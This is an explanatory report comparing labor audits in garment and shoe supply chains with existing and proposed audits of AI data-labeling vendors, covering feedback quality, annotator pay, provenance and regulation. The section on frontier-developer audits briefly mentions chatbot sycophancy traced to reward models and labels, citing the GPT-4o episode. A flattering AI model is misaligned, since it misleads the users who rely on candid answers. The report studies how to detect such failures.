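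Meta and Mercor may already have data for another test. If they kept the labels from Musen and Nova, they could have someone recheck a random sample from each without knowing which project it came from. This would show whether the cheaper labels were worse, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of pay, since the supervision also changed and some of the workers probably did too.

### The records an auditor would need from the buyer

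To find out whether the developer's terms are causing bad feedback, an auditor needs records that the vendor may not have or may not be free to share.

| Buyer's record | What the auditor could find out |
|---|---|
| Rates paid to the vendor, alongside annotators' actual pay | Whether the price covers careful work, training and unpaid waiting, and who benefited from a pay cut |
| Time limits per task and delivery dates | Whether annotators get more time for longer material and more detailed rules |
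| Changes to orders and guidelines | Whether annotators had paid time to learn new rules, and which labels followed the old ones |
| Rules for rejecting work | Whether annotators get reasons and an appeal, and whether their pay depends on giving a particular answer |

To judge a time limit, the auditor can have competent people do a sample of the tasks carefully, with no limit, and record how long each task takes. If half of the tasks take more than eight minutes and the limit is five, the limit is a likely cause of careless work, and the auditor can learn this without catching a careless annotator. Even an eight-minute limit would be too short for half of the tasks, so the auditor should look at the full range of times, not just the median.

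The proofreading experiment suggests that people try harder when bad work might go unpaid, so a developer has some reason to keep rejection rules. But the experiment dealt with spelling mistakes, which are mistakes whoever checks them. Rejecting judgments about tone or harm without explanation encourages annotators to guess what the reviewers like, as bonuses for agreement do.

The records of rates matter most when pay falls. The reporting on Musen and Nova doesn't establish whether Meta paid Mercor less or Mercor kept a larger share. If Meta cut its price, telling Mercor to treat annotators better wouldn't address the cause. If Mercor kept more of the money, Meta could pay a higher price and see no improvement in the feedback. To tell which happened, an auditor would need Meta's contracts and invoices as well as Mercor's payroll.

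## What made factories comply?

An auditor who can see both the buyer's and the supplier's records can find out what went wrong and who caused it, but someone still has to act on the report. In Gujarat a state regulator could do so, but a clothing brand can often ignore a bad report and keep placing orders.

### The warnings at Tod's

Prosecutors in Milan say that the Italian shoemaker Tod's did this for years. In November 2025 they put the company and three of its managers under investigation for the suspected exploitation of 53 Chinese workers in six workshops. They also asked a judge to ban the company's advertising for six months. According to Bloomberg's *Italy Seeks Ad Ban on Fashion Brand Tod's in Labor Probe* (2025), investigators accuse Tod's of "intentional blindness" to the abuses.

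Loro Piana's audits had failed to expose the workshops that made its jackets, but Tod's auditors did find the problems, if the prosecutors are right. Tod's had hired the inspection company Bureau Veritas, whose visits revealed "numerous indications of exploitation", according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tod's, three suspects in caporalato*. La Conceria's *Labour exploitation, Milan Prosecutor's Office investigates Tod's and three of its managers*, citing the newspaper Corriere della Sera, reports that the audits identified problems at 15 suppliers in 2023, 24 in 2024 and 28 in 2025. The prosecutors argue that Tod's paid for these reports and disregarded them, so its safeguards were "cosmetic".

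The rising numbers don't prove that Tod's did nothing. Auditors may have visited more suppliers each year, and the totals don't show how serious the problems were or whether the same suppliers kept appearing. If a supplier had the same violation three years in a row and its orders were never interrupted, that would be much stronger evidence of inaction.

Tod's says it obeys labor law, constantly checks its workshops and has them sign agreements on working conditions before they start, according to Retail Insight Network. Its founder, Diego Della Valle, has defended its conduct. Tod's also told the judge it had cut all ties with the four subcontractors under investigation, according to Cyprus Mail's *Facing allegations of labour abuse, shoemaker Tod's buys time* (2025).

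The case has moved slowly. Prosecutors had earlier asked for judicial administration, the measure a court imposed on Loro Piana. A Milan appeals court found the request well founded but ruled that the case belonged to another region's courts. Italy's Court of Cassation rejected the prosecutor's appeal in November 2025, so the request failed over jurisdiction (Caruso, 2026). CE Report's *Italian court confirms Ancona jurisdiction in Tod's labor case* quotes a statement in which Tod's complained about the "concerning timing" of the new allegations, which came as the prosecutor lost that appeal. The judge postponed the hearing on the advertising ban from December 2025 to February 2026 to give Tod's time to improve its controls. Monaci, in *Tod's hearing postponed 'Controls in the supply chain implemented'*, reports a second postponement, to April 20, 2026, before any judge had decided on the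 ban.

Monaci also describes the controls that Tod's promised. Suppliers will have to declare their subcontractors, and inspectors will arrive unannounced to compare the orders placed with the materials on site. These checks should help find hidden workshops. Tod's also promised that it will be able to block high-risk suppliers, which is more relevant to the prosecutors' main complaint that the company already knew about problems and kept buying. An AI developer could be similarly tempted to keep using a vendor's feedback if an audit discredited it a week before a training run.

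The prosecutors' use of the audits as evidence could also discourage other brands from commissioning audits, though the Loro Piana case showed that ignorance is a poor defense, at least in Italy.

### Gap's failing grade

In 2016, the clothing retailer Gap Inc changed how it responded to poor audit results, which let researchers compare its old and new approaches. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) covers repeated audits of 1,366 factories in 33 countries from 2010 to 2019. Gap supplied the data but didn't pay for the study or control its conclusions.

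Auditors visited each factory about once a year, for one or two days, and could record more than 700 kinds of violation. A computer deducted points for each violation, more for serious ones, and a factory failed if its score fell below a fixed threshold. Every factory, including those that passed, received a list of corrections to make.

Until mid-2016, Gap mostly cooperated with factories that failed audits. Its labor-standards staff contacted them more often and helped them deal with the causes of violations, such as poor scheduling that led to overtime. Factories rarely lost orders for failing. From mid-2016, Gap continued this help, but the managers who placed the orders also got involved and warned failing factories that they could lose Gap's business if they failed later audits. Gap usually gave them a second chance, but in 2017 and 2018 it dropped many more failing factories than before,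 especially those that had failed twice in a row.

Simply checking whether factories improved after failing would be misleading. A factory may fail because the auditors came on an unusually bad day, and it will then tend to do better next time whatever the buyer does. Amengual and Distelhorst therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares factories just below the threshold with factories just above it:

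effect of failing = predicted next score just below the threshold - predicted next score just above it

Two such factories might differ by a single blocked exit, so they should be alike in most other respects. If the grade makes no difference, their next scores should be about the same on average. If the factories that barely failed score clearly higher next time, the failing grade probably caused the improvement. The researchers predicted the two average scores by fitting a line to the scores on each side of the threshold, giving the most weight to the factories closest to it.

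The method wouldn't work if factories could do just enough to pass. Amengual and Distelhorst argue that this was practically impossible because factories couldn't predict which violations auditors would find, and auditors learned the score only after leaving the factory. Scores didn't cluster just above the threshold, which supports their argument. The two groups of factories were also similar in most of the ways the researchers checked, including size, location and earlier scores.

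| Period and auditors | Consequence of failing | Effect on next score, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014, all audits | Extra help | -1.2 (-4.0 to 1.6) |
| 2015 to mid-2016, all audits | Extra help | -2.2 (-19.6 to 15.1) |
| Mid-2016 to 2019, all audits | Help and a threat to future orders | +11.6 (2.8 to 20.4) |
| 2010–2014, Better Work audits only | Extra help | -4.3 (-14.8 to 6.2) |
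| Mid-2016 to 2019, Better Work audits only | Help and a threat to future orders | +29.3 (5.5 to 53.1) |

The 11.6-point improvement is about 0.8 standard deviations, and it made a factory 22 percentage points less likely to fail its next audit. Before Gap threatened to withdraw orders, a failing grade had almost no effect.

Better Work, the source of the last two rows, is a program run by the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank's International Finance Corporation. Amengual and Distelhorst repeated their analysis with Better Work's audits because they couldn't rule out bias in Gap's own audits. Better Work sends two officials without warning, and they generally don't know the details of how buyers grade factories. Their audits show the same pattern, but the estimate for the later period relies on only 26 to 40 audits, depending on the method. These audits are good evidence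 that failing factories improved, but there are too few to show reliably how much.

A factory that fears losing its orders has more reason to hide violations, so a better score might partly reflect better concealment. Better Work's unannounced visits make concealment harder, but factories can still keep false payroll records all year.

The second row of the table is weak evidence. Because Gap changed its scoring system in 2015, the cleanest comparison would be between the periods just before and just after mid-2016, but the estimate for the earlier period is so uncertain that it is compatible with an effect as large as 11.6 points. The evidence that cooperation alone had no effect therefore comes mainly from 2010 to 2014, when other conditions may have been different. The researchers checked some other explanations. Leaving out Bangladesh, where safety programs had changed a great deal, didn't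 alter the result, and Gap's managers said in interviews that the threat was the only major change in what a failing grade meant.

The study also doesn't show that helping factories is useless. Factories that passed got lists of corrections too, so the first two rows measure only the added effect of the failing grade and the extra attention. The help continued after 2016, so the study can't show whether threats would have worked without it.

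### Suppliers with something to lose

The threat worked mainly on factories that had supplied Gap for at least six years. Failing an audit raised their next score by about 26 points. For newer suppliers the increase was about 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between the groups is only borderline significant, but it makes sense because an established supplier is likely to earn more from the relationship and to find it harder to replace. Gap also often bought more than a third of a factory's output. Amengual and Distelhorst cite research that found relationships between buyers and suppliers in Bangladesh lasted only two years on average. A similar threat might have less effect there.

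AI developers have some of Gap's advantages. Mercor, for example, gets most of its revenue from them, so it would have good reason to take a major customer's threat seriously. However, Mercor was founded in 2023, so no developer has had a six-year relationship with it. A vendor also has less reason to spend money on keeping a project that it expects to end next month.

Even Gap's failing factories improved only partly. After the change in 2016, they averaged 21.6 violations at the audit they failed and 16.3 at the next one. The most serious violations fell from 0.8 to 0.2 per factory. Part of this decline would probably have happened anyway, because factories are more likely to fail an audit when they have unusually many violations. Amengual and Distelhorst expect suppliers to stop improving once they have a passing grade, and suggest that buyers may need to keep raising the standard. A labeling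 vendor that has to get 80 percent of gold items right would have little commercial reason to aim for 95 percent.

### Factories that don't know how to improve

Threats can't help a manager who doesn't know how to schedule production without overtime. Many researchers and companies have therefore favored cooperation, and Amengual and Distelhorst cite considerable evidence supporting this approach. Studies have found better compliance or working conditions where suppliers adopted certified management systems, reorganized production or changed how they calculated pay. Factories also improved more when auditors worked with them more cooperatively. Most of this help went well beyond a list of corrections, which may explain why it worked when Gap's early approach apparently didn't.

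Boudreau (2023), in *Multinational enforcement of labor law*, tested a combination of training and pressure in Bangladesh. After the Rana Plaza collapse, the government required factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers but was poorly equipped to enforce the rule. Boudreau worked with the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of 29 clothing buyers that included Walmart and Target. The Alliance enforced the rule at a randomly chosen half of 84 factories first, and at the rest later. It gave committee members in the first group a little training, then monitored their factories closely for six months through reports, phone calls and visits.

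The committees met more often and assessed more risks. Compliance with the law rose by 0.20 standard deviations, and an index of physical safety and safety awareness rose by 0.15. At the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15 to 16 percent. Boudreau found no sign that factories had cut wages or jobs to compensate, and productivity didn't fall noticeably. Four or five months later, compliance was still higher, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant.

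These gains are small, and they came mostly from factories that were already well managed. Badly managed factories didn't improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. A buyer that applies the same pressure to every supplier may therefore help least where conditions are worst. The same could be true of labeling vendors, since a warning from a buyer won't teach a vendor how to write clear guidelines.

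The experiment also shows how official records can mislead. Factories' injury registers recorded slightly more injuries after the committees became stronger, even though fewer workers went to the clinic. Boudreau attributes this to people becoming more willing to report minor injuries. An auditor who relied on the registers would have concluded that the committees had made factories more dangerous. Likewise, a vendor that starts recording more cases of chatbot use may have become more honest about them.

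### A contract that also bound the brands

Gap could change its mind about penalties at any time. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which clothing brands and unions signed in May 2013, gave participating brands less of that freedom. Joining was voluntary, but the contract was legally binding on brands that signed. More than 200 brands eventually joined.

Independent engineers inspected about 1,600 factories for fire, electrical and structural hazards. The Accord published their reports and each factory's repair plan and progress. If a factory refused to make repairs, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it, so the factory couldn't refuse one brand and keep selling to the others. This should have made the threat more serious than any a small buyer could make alone.

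The brands also had to agree to prices and terms that made the repairs affordable, and the unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke its promises. The unions brought two cases, and one brand settled in 2018 for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs. The arbitration clause addressed the complaint that auditors examine suppliers and ignore buyers, though Anner's price data suggest that brands as a whole didn't start paying Bangladeshi factories more.

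The Accord reported that by 2018 its factories had repaired more than 80 percent of the hazards found in the first inspections. That is a strong record, and engineers can verify a new fire door far more easily than an auditor can verify that nobody was harassed. But the figure doesn't show how many repairs factories would have made without the Accord. The Alliance, whose agreement gave unions no comparable role, also reported that its factories had completed most of their repairs. The repair rates therefore don't show that the unions' legal powers made factories comply.

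### What changed for Bangladeshi workers

Repairs are only one part of working conditions. Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath, in an article for VoxEU, estimated the combined effect of everything that changed for garment workers after Rana Plaza. They used six rounds of a national labor survey from 2003 to 2016, which does not depend on factory auditors. They compared garment workers with workers in other industries, weighting those industries so that their trends in wages, hours, contracts and working conditions before the collapse resembled the garment industry's. The method assumes that the two groups would have continued to follow similar trends if Rana Plaza had not collapsed.

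Working conditions, including safety and benefits, improved by 0.45 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. But women's wages, which were about 20 percent higher than the comparison predicted in 2013, were close to the prediction in 2015 and 25 percent below it in 2016. By then women were also working 3.4 more hours a week and were 19 percentage points less likely to have a written contract. Factories may have paid for better conditions partly by spending less on women's wages. The researchers couldn't say whether workers were better off overall.

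Nobody can attribute these changes to the Accord alone. The minimum wage rose in the same period, the Alliance ran its own safety program, and brands may have begun to avoid factories that subcontracted. The comparison with other industries measures the combined effect of everything that happened to the garment industry in those few years. Comparing Accord factories with other garment factories wouldn't fully solve the problem, because Accord factories supplied brands that cared enough about safety or their reputations to sign, and so may already have been different.

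The results also suggest that measuring a reform only by what it targets can miss harm elsewhere. An auditor checking only fire exits would have reported steady progress while women's pay was falling. Similarly, if an AI developer penalized vendors only for errors on gold items, which have known answers, vendors might offset the cost of extra checking by giving annotators less time for other questions.

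### Naming factories in Cambodia

Publicity can pressure a factory even when no single buyer threatens it. Better Factories Cambodia, an ILO program that later became part of Better Work, began inspecting garment factories in 2001. Cambodia had a strong incentive to cooperate because a trade agreement allowed it to export more clothing to the United States if working conditions improved. In its early years, the program published the names of factories that hadn't fixed their violations. It stopped in 2006 and resumed in 2014.

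Debra Ang, Drusilla Brown, Rajeev Dehejia and Raymond Robertson followed inspection results before and after the program stopped publicly naming factories. They found that compliance kept improving afterward, but more slowly, and that factories generally didn't revert to noncompliance. Robertson later found that the return of public disclosure increased compliance.

The two studies support each other, since compliance changed in the expected direction both when disclosure ended and when it resumed. They are still weaker evidence than an experiment, because the program changed its policy for the whole country at once and other things changed too. For example, the American export quotas had ended shortly before 2006, and the loss of that incentive may partly explain the slower improvement. Improvement also tends to slow once factories have fixed the easiest problems.

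Disclosure works only if someone reads the results and cares about them. A brand with a reputation to protect may avoid a factory on a public list, but a wholesaler selling unbranded shirts may not. Buyers also can't react to evidence they never see, such as the workers' payslips at V.K. Garment.

### Should workers do the enforcing?

Most of these programs leave enforcement to buyers and inspectors. Advocates of worker-driven enforcement think this is the basic mistake. In their view, an auditor who visits for two days can't replace workers who see violations every day, and workers won't speak honestly to an outsider who can't protect them after leaving. These advocates want workers' organizations to help write the rules, hear complaints and enforce contracts with buyers.

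Their leading example is the Fair Food Program, which the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organization, started in Florida's tomato fields around 2011. Large buyers such as Walmart and McDonald's sign binding agreements to pay a small premium and to stop buying from growers that the program suspends. Workers learn about their rights from other farmworkers during paid hours and can call a hotline at any time. An independent council investigates complaints and audits the farms. Its auditors aim to interview at least half of the workers present, whereas Gap's auditors interviewed 5 to 50 people at factories that typically employed around 800.

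The program has recovered unpaid wages and removed abusive supervisors in an industry where American prosecutors had brought several forced-labor cases. This is good evidence that a complaint system can uncover abuses and get them corrected. It is weaker evidence of how much better the program is than a well-run audit, because much of it comes from the program's own records and nobody assigned farms to the program at random. Florida's tomato industry was also an unusually favorable place to start. A few large buyers had great influence over growers in one region, and the Coalition had spent years organizing workers and campaigning against fast-food chains.

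People who would rather reform auditing can reply that few suppliers have such an organization, and that random assignment of auditors, central payment and unannounced visits could be introduced sooner. The Gap study partly supports them, since it found improvement in a program that the buyer ran without giving workers formal power. But it also weakens the case for concentrating on better detection, because Gap's inspections already found plenty of violations before 2016, and the improvement appears to have come from the threat to future orders.

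Boudreau's experiment doesn't settle the dispute. Stronger committees improved the flow of information between workers and managers, as the advocates would expect, but achieved little in badly managed factories. But the committees included managers and couldn't stop a buyer's orders, so they had much less power than the Coalition. The two sides also overlap in practice. The Fair Food Program relies on audits as well as complaints, and, like Gap's later program, it uses lost sales as a penalty.

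Worker-driven enforcement would be better suited to problems caused by managers than to cheating by annotators. Annotators know when a deadline is too short or when a manager tells them to ignore the guidelines, and a protected hotline would let them report it. But while factory workers are usually the victims of the violations that auditors look for, an annotator who rents an account or copies a chatbot's answers benefits from the violation. She has no reason to report herself, and colleagues who do the same have little reason to report her.

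## What audits of labeling vendors exist or have been proposed?

Most existing schemes for labeling vendors began with concern about how annotators are paid and treated. Labor researchers and human rights advisers designed them, so they resemble the social audits of clothing factories and provide little information about the feedback itself. Some newer laws and standards cover labels, but they mostly leave developers to check them.

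### Questions for buyers to ask

Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit that brings together AI developers and civil society groups, has worked on annotators' conditions since 2020. In August 2024, it asked for public comment on two tools introduced in its *Protecting AI's Essential Workers*. PAI has since finalized both, according to its *Responsible AI Starts with the Data Supply Chain*.

The first tool, Partnership on AI's draft *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance*, lists questions for a developer to discuss with a vendor before hiring it, during contract negotiations, during the work and afterward. Some could reveal causes of bad feedback. For example, the developer asks whether the vendor set its pay rates by timing people on the task, and whether that time included reading the instructions. Once the work starts, the two companies are supposed to compare productivity targets with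 how long tasks actually take. Other questions cover the buyer's own terms, including who pays for better conditions and what happens if the vendor breaks its promises.

The draft has no question about whether the vendor passes work to other companies. The second tool, Partnership on AI's *Transparency Template* (2024), comes closer. It has fields for developers to report which countries their annotators are in, what share they hire directly, and what share come through contracts, platforms or managed service providers (companies that run a project for a client). The draft includes a note that a managed service provider may use subcontractors, but no question about who they are.

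Vendors don't have to prove their answers to the draft questions from Partnership on AI (PAI). PAI's *Public Comment* form explains that the drafts set no expected answers or types of evidence because vendors vary so much and PAI was "wary of setting an arbitrary ceiling". That makes sense for a guide to conversations, but a vendor could answer every question by describing policies it doesn't follow.

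No one has published an evaluation of whether buyers who use these tools get better conditions for annotators or better feedback. Partnership on AI's 2022 case study, *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at DeepMind*, describes how DeepMind adopted PAI's earlier recommendations and how doing so affected the organization. PAI published it to inspire other developers, so it is better evidence that a large lab can adopt the recommendations than that the recommendations work.

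### Fairwork's scores

Fairwork, a research project based at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Berlin Social Science Center, uses its own researchers to score companies on five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each principle is worth two points, and a company can earn the second only if it has earned the first. The researchers read public documents, question managers and interview workers, whom they pay for their time. The company then sees a provisional score and can submit more evidence, or change its policies, before the score becomes final. A missing point means that Fairwork lacked proof of compliance, not necessarily that it found a violation.

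The best evidence on whether this process changes anything comes from Sama, a data annotation company with more than 3,000 workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda, because Fairwork assessed it again two years later. In 2023, Fairwork initially scored Sama 0 out of 10. After Sama made 24 changes and commitments, its score rose to 5. In the follow-up, Fairwork (2025) couldn't confirm that Sama had kept seven of those commitments, and lowered the score to 3.

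The drop doesn't necessarily mean that conditions got worse, because a commitment could earn a point in 2023 but had to have led to a real improvement in 2025. Some conditions had improved, and workers' contracts now lasted as long as their projects. The follow-up still shows that a score based partly on promises can be too high, and a buyer relying on the 2023 score wouldn't have known this for two years.

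Fairwork continued to award some points for written policy changes. Sama workers said in 2025 that they could go unpaid for meetings and for correcting their own tasks. Sama rewrote its overtime policy to count this time as paid work and told its staff, and Fairwork awarded it the point for paying at least the minimum wage. The policy matters for quality because people who aren't paid for corrections have less reason to make them carefully. But only a later check of payslips could show whether Sama followed it.

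Sama agreed to the follow-up but refused to let the researchers visit its sites or survey its whole workforce. The researchers instead recruited 32 workers through unions, worker groups and social media. Managers would have found it hard to coach these workers, but those with complaints were probably more likely to volunteer. The assessment also left out workers in India whom Sama engages through another company. These workers make up only 1 percent of its workforce, but they would be the hardest for a buyer to see.

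Appen, another large data company, gave the researchers more access. It hosted a visit to its site in Imus, Philippines, and invited staff there to take a survey. Fairwork (2025) received 129 valid responses from about 1,400 workers, interviewed 14 people and gave Appen 4 out of 10. That score covers one site, while Appen claims a remote workforce of more than a million.

One annotator at Imus, whom Fairwork calls Marites, tags items in thousands of images a day. She said colleagues click her mouse when she goes to the toilet so that her recorded working time doesn't fall short. Fairwork presents this as a sign of stressful monitoring, but it is also evidence that the site's activity records can be false, which would matter a lot to an auditor checking provenance. Workers who trust an interviewer enough to discuss their conditions may mention such practices unprompted.

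The two kinds of audit can also conflict. Fairwork's principles require companies to avoid excessive surveillance, and the improvements it lists at Appen include the decision to stop monitoring remote workers with a program called Time Doctor. An auditor of provenance might have wanted the program's records, although Marites's story suggests they would have been less informative than they looked.

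The newest assessment, Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026), covers Tinkogroup, an Estonian company with about 55 contractors, mostly in Ukraine. Twenty-three of them answered the survey, a much larger share than at Appen. Tinkogroup made 15 changes in a few months, nearly all of them new or rewritten documents. Fairwork cautions that the effect of the main policies will depend on how the company applies them. Fairwork gave no score, which its method allows. According to Tinkogroup's management, the company doesn't subcontract.

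### Fairwork's certification

Fairwork also certifies companies that buy or use data work, including AI developers. Fairwork's *Certification Pathways* describes four phases:

1. Fairwork maps the company's suppliers, interviews workers and audits conditions against the five principles.
2. The company and Fairwork agree on a plan to fix the problems.
3. The company carries out the plan, and Fairwork trains its purchasing staff and suppliers.
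4. Fairwork returns, usually after 12 to 24 months, interviews workers again and checks what has changed.

A company can display the Fairwork Onboard badge well before the last phase. Fairwork's documents differ on whether the company earns it during the first phase or after the second, but either way nobody has yet checked any of the company's fixes. The later badge, Fairwork Endorsed, means considerably more because it requires the follow-up audit. Fairwork can suspend or revoke a company's badge for misuse or for failing to meet the follow-up standards.

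The company seeking certification gets a price quote based on the number and location of its suppliers. The audit report stays confidential unless the company chooses to publish it, according to Fairwork's FAQ page. The public may therefore see a badge but not the problems the auditors found. The study of Sama was more independent because the German government funded it, Sama paid nothing, and Fairwork published the results.

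Fairwork's *Building Fair AI Supply Chains* reports that its work has led companies to make 321 positive changes. Sama's seven unconfirmed commitments raise the question of how many of those changes lasted. Fairwork has published no comparison of certified and uncertified companies, and its method does not test the quality of annotators' judgments.

### Looking past the first supplier

Other proposals borrow from human rights due diligence, in which a company looks for harm to people in its supply chain, tries to prevent it and reports on what it has done. In *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain*, Johnston (2025) notes that abuses in making AI have received less scrutiny than harms from using it.

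*Human Layer of AI* (Runyon, 2025), a Thomson Reuters Institute article based on advice from Keri Lloyd of the consultancy Article One, recommends that buyers find out how many companies stand between them and the annotators. Buyers should then document how each company protects its workers, down to second-tier suppliers (hired by the vendor) and third-tier suppliers (hired by the second tier). The article also recommends that buyers check whether their own prices, deadlines and payment terms force suppliers to cut corners.

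Such a map would help with provenance as well as labor rights, because an auditor can't check the identities of annotators whose employer she has never heard of. But a buyer that relies on vendors to name their subcontractors will miss the ones they hide, as Loro Piana says it did. Runyon also argues that overwork and stress directly affect data quality, which is plausible, but the article includes no measurements.

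On February 19, 2026, the OECD published voluntary due diligence guidance for AI companies, covering both data suppliers and developers. Partnership on AI says the guidance incorporates its recommendations on data work. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, welcomed the approach but was disappointed that the text "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI". The consultancy BSR runs a working group on the same subject, whose planned work includes a human rights assessment of the whole sector. BSR's *Labor Rights in the AI Data Supply Chain* limits membership in the group to AI developers, which excludes annotators.

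Some due diligence is compulsory. The law firm Freshfields points to the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive and to national supply chain laws. The EU narrowed the directive in early 2026. It will now apply from July 2029, and only to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in annual turnover, and to foreign companies with €1.5 billion in annual turnover within the EU. The foreign companies could include the largest American developers. Germany's law is already in force, but it requires routine checks only of a company's own operations and direct suppliers. A company has to investigate indirect suppliers only if it has specific indications of a violation.

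These laws could eventually lead developers to find out who employs their annotators. But they protect workers and the environment, so a vendor that paid and treated its workers well would comply even if its annotators had copied every answer from a chatbot.

### Laws and standards on labels

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act regulates the data used to train AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must manage how they prepare this data, including annotation and labeling, and the data must be as free of errors as possible for its purpose. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. A general chatbot isn't usually a high-risk system, so Article 10 wouldn't normally cover the feedback that teaches it how candid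 to be.

Developers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to keep technical documentation that describes where their training data came from and how they selected it. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, provides a standard form on which developers describe the methods and resources used to annotate data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the law's documentation requirements still apply to it.

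Regulators can request this documentation, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply. An official could learn what kind of vendor a developer bought comparisons from and how that vendor was supposed to produce them. But the form doesn't require anyone to judge a sample of the labels again. A developer that didn't know its annotators were renting accounts could unknowingly give false information on the form.

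ISO/IEC 5259-4, an international standard published in 2024, gives guidelines for managing the quality of machine learning data. It covers how to organize the labeling of training data and has a section on reinforcement learning, so it is closer to a labeling vendor's daily work than an information-security standard would be. The requirements for managing data quality are in a companion standard, ISO/IEC 5259-3. Following both would show that an organization had a sensible process, but not that its labelers' judgments about qualities such as tact were sound.

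Chinese regulations in force since August 2023 require companies that develop generative AI for the public to write clear labeling rules, train annotators, assess the quality of labeling and check a sample of labels for accuracy. During an inspection, a company must explain its training data and labeling rules to officials.

A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee requires a reviewer to approve every safety-related label and bars the same person from both labeling and reviewing within one task. It also tells companies to give annotators enough time for each task. A voluntary national standard on the security of annotation for generative AI, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect in November 2025. It covers annotation platforms, labeling rules, annotators and the checking of their work.

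The Chinese rules are unusual in requiring people to recheck labels, but the company arranges the review itself. The reviewer checks whether each label follows the labeling rules, which include the state's restrictions on political content. This suits annotators whose job is to apply someone else's standard, but it wouldn't reveal their own opinions. A chatbot's answer could also pass review if the annotator and the reviewer both consulted the same chatbot. No one has published an evaluation of whether the standard has made labels more accurate.

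### Audits of the developers themselves

Other proposals call for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Miles Brundage and colleagues at AVERI, a research institute that promotes such audits, published *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. The paper proposes that auditors get secure access to confidential information and verify developers' claims about safety and security, instead of only testing finished models. Its four levels of assurance range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors.

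The proposed audits would cover risks including misuse, stolen models and unintended behavior. Sycophancy could count as unintended behavior, so an auditor might trace it back to a reward model and then to the labels behind it. Such a trace would have been useful after the GPT-4o episode. But the proposal includes no test for purchased feedback, and an auditor with limited time might reasonably start with security or dangerous capabilities.

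Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require developers of the most advanced models to assess risks, allow outside testing and host evaluators inside the company, and it would let the government block risky training. None of these measures is aimed at labeling vendors, but an evaluator inside a developer would be well placed to ask for label files, vendor contracts and rejection rates, if the law allowed it. The plan is still a proposal, so it has no results to evaluate.

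### A market that scores annotators

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the vendor's quality control with a market run on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company can alter. The wider system is for auditing AI models' reasoning, and annotation is one suggested use.

A customer puts down a deposit and describes the task. Several annotators, typically three to five, label each item, and each commits to an answer before seeing the others'. AI models then check the labels for consistency, and hidden gold items test accuracy. Good labels go on the blockchain with a quality score. Annotators whose labels score badly can lose money they have deposited, as well as some of their reputation. The score is a weighted sum:

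quality = w1 × agreement + w2 × gold items + w3 × consistency + w4 × expertise

Here w1 to w4 are the weights. Agreement is how closely different annotators' labels for an item match, consistency is how well a label fits the annotator's past pattern, and expertise reflects credentials.

Suppose the overall score is the average of its four parts, each scored from 0 to 1. On the candor comparisons that divide people 60 to 40, careful annotators score 0.52 for agreement. If they also score 0.95 on gold items, 0.8 for consistency and 0.9 for expertise, their overall score is 0.79. If they all copied one chatbot that always answers a given comparison the same way, agreement and consistency would rise to 1. With the other two parts unchanged, the overall score would rise to 0.96, and the blockchain would permanently certify the copied labels as better.

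The penalties could make this worse. In a worked example for the system's auditors, an auditor earns 6 units for voting with the consensus and loses 8 units up to half the time for voting against it, an average loss of up to 4 units per vote. If the annotation market used the same payments, an annotator who honestly reported a minority view on every question would lose as much as the example's malicious auditor, who always votes wrongly. She could earn 6 units per vote by reporting the majority's opinion instead.

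Huang, Tan and colleagues prove that their auditing system tolerates a good deal of hostile voting, but the proof assumes that auditors err independently. They acknowledge this and suggest using models from different families. They also say it would need to be adapted for ethical reasoning. They tested the system on auditing models' reasoning and controlling AI agents, but not on the annotation market, which they only describe. The design might work reasonably well for factual labels with reliable gold items.

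### The schemes compared

The second column refers to the four claims a vendor makes about its feedback, which concern soundness, identity, human authorship and working conditions.

| Scheme | Claims it tests | Who pays | Unannounced checks | Subcontractors | What becomes public | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAI's two tools | None; they ask about conditions and skills | Buyer and vendor | None | Asks how workers are hired, not who the subcontractors are | Whatever the buyer reports | Whatever the contract says |
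| Fairwork's vendor assessments | Conditions | The German government, for Sama | None described | In the principles, but left out at Sama | A report, sometimes with a score | Fewer points, recommendations |
| Fairwork certification | Conditions | The company seeking it | None described | Covered | A badge; the report only if the company agrees | A repair plan, possible loss of the badge |
| EU due diligence directive | Conditions, as labor rights | Buyer | Not required | Covered | An annual statement | Official orders, fines |
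| EU AI Act and code of practice | None directly; they require records and data management | Developer | Regulators can request documents | Only through the developer | Little about annotation | Fines |
| ISO/IEC 5259-4 | None directly; guidance on quality processes | The organization using it | None required | Can be included | Nothing required | No penalty |
| China's annotation rules | Soundness, by sampling and review | Developer or vendor | Official inspections possible | Only through the developer | Nothing routine | Relabeling, official penalties |
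| Audits of frontier developers | None specifically | Not settled | Continuous at the highest level | Not specifically | Not settled | Not settled |
| TRUST | Soundness, mainly by agreement and gold items; credentials | Customers | Hidden gold items | Not covered | Quality scores | Lost deposit and reputation |

The main gap is that no scheme has an independent person recheck a random sample of the judgments a developer has bought. Fairwork uses independent researchers, but they study working conditions. China's rules require labels to be rechecked, but the company that needs the labels arranges the recheck. TRUST moves the checking away from the vendor, but relies heavily on agreement among annotators.

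The schemes cover provenance even less. None includes surprise calls to find out who is using an account, and none tests whether a person or a chatbot made a choice. TRUST counts credentials toward its score, but someone who rents an expert's account would also get credit for the expert's credentials.

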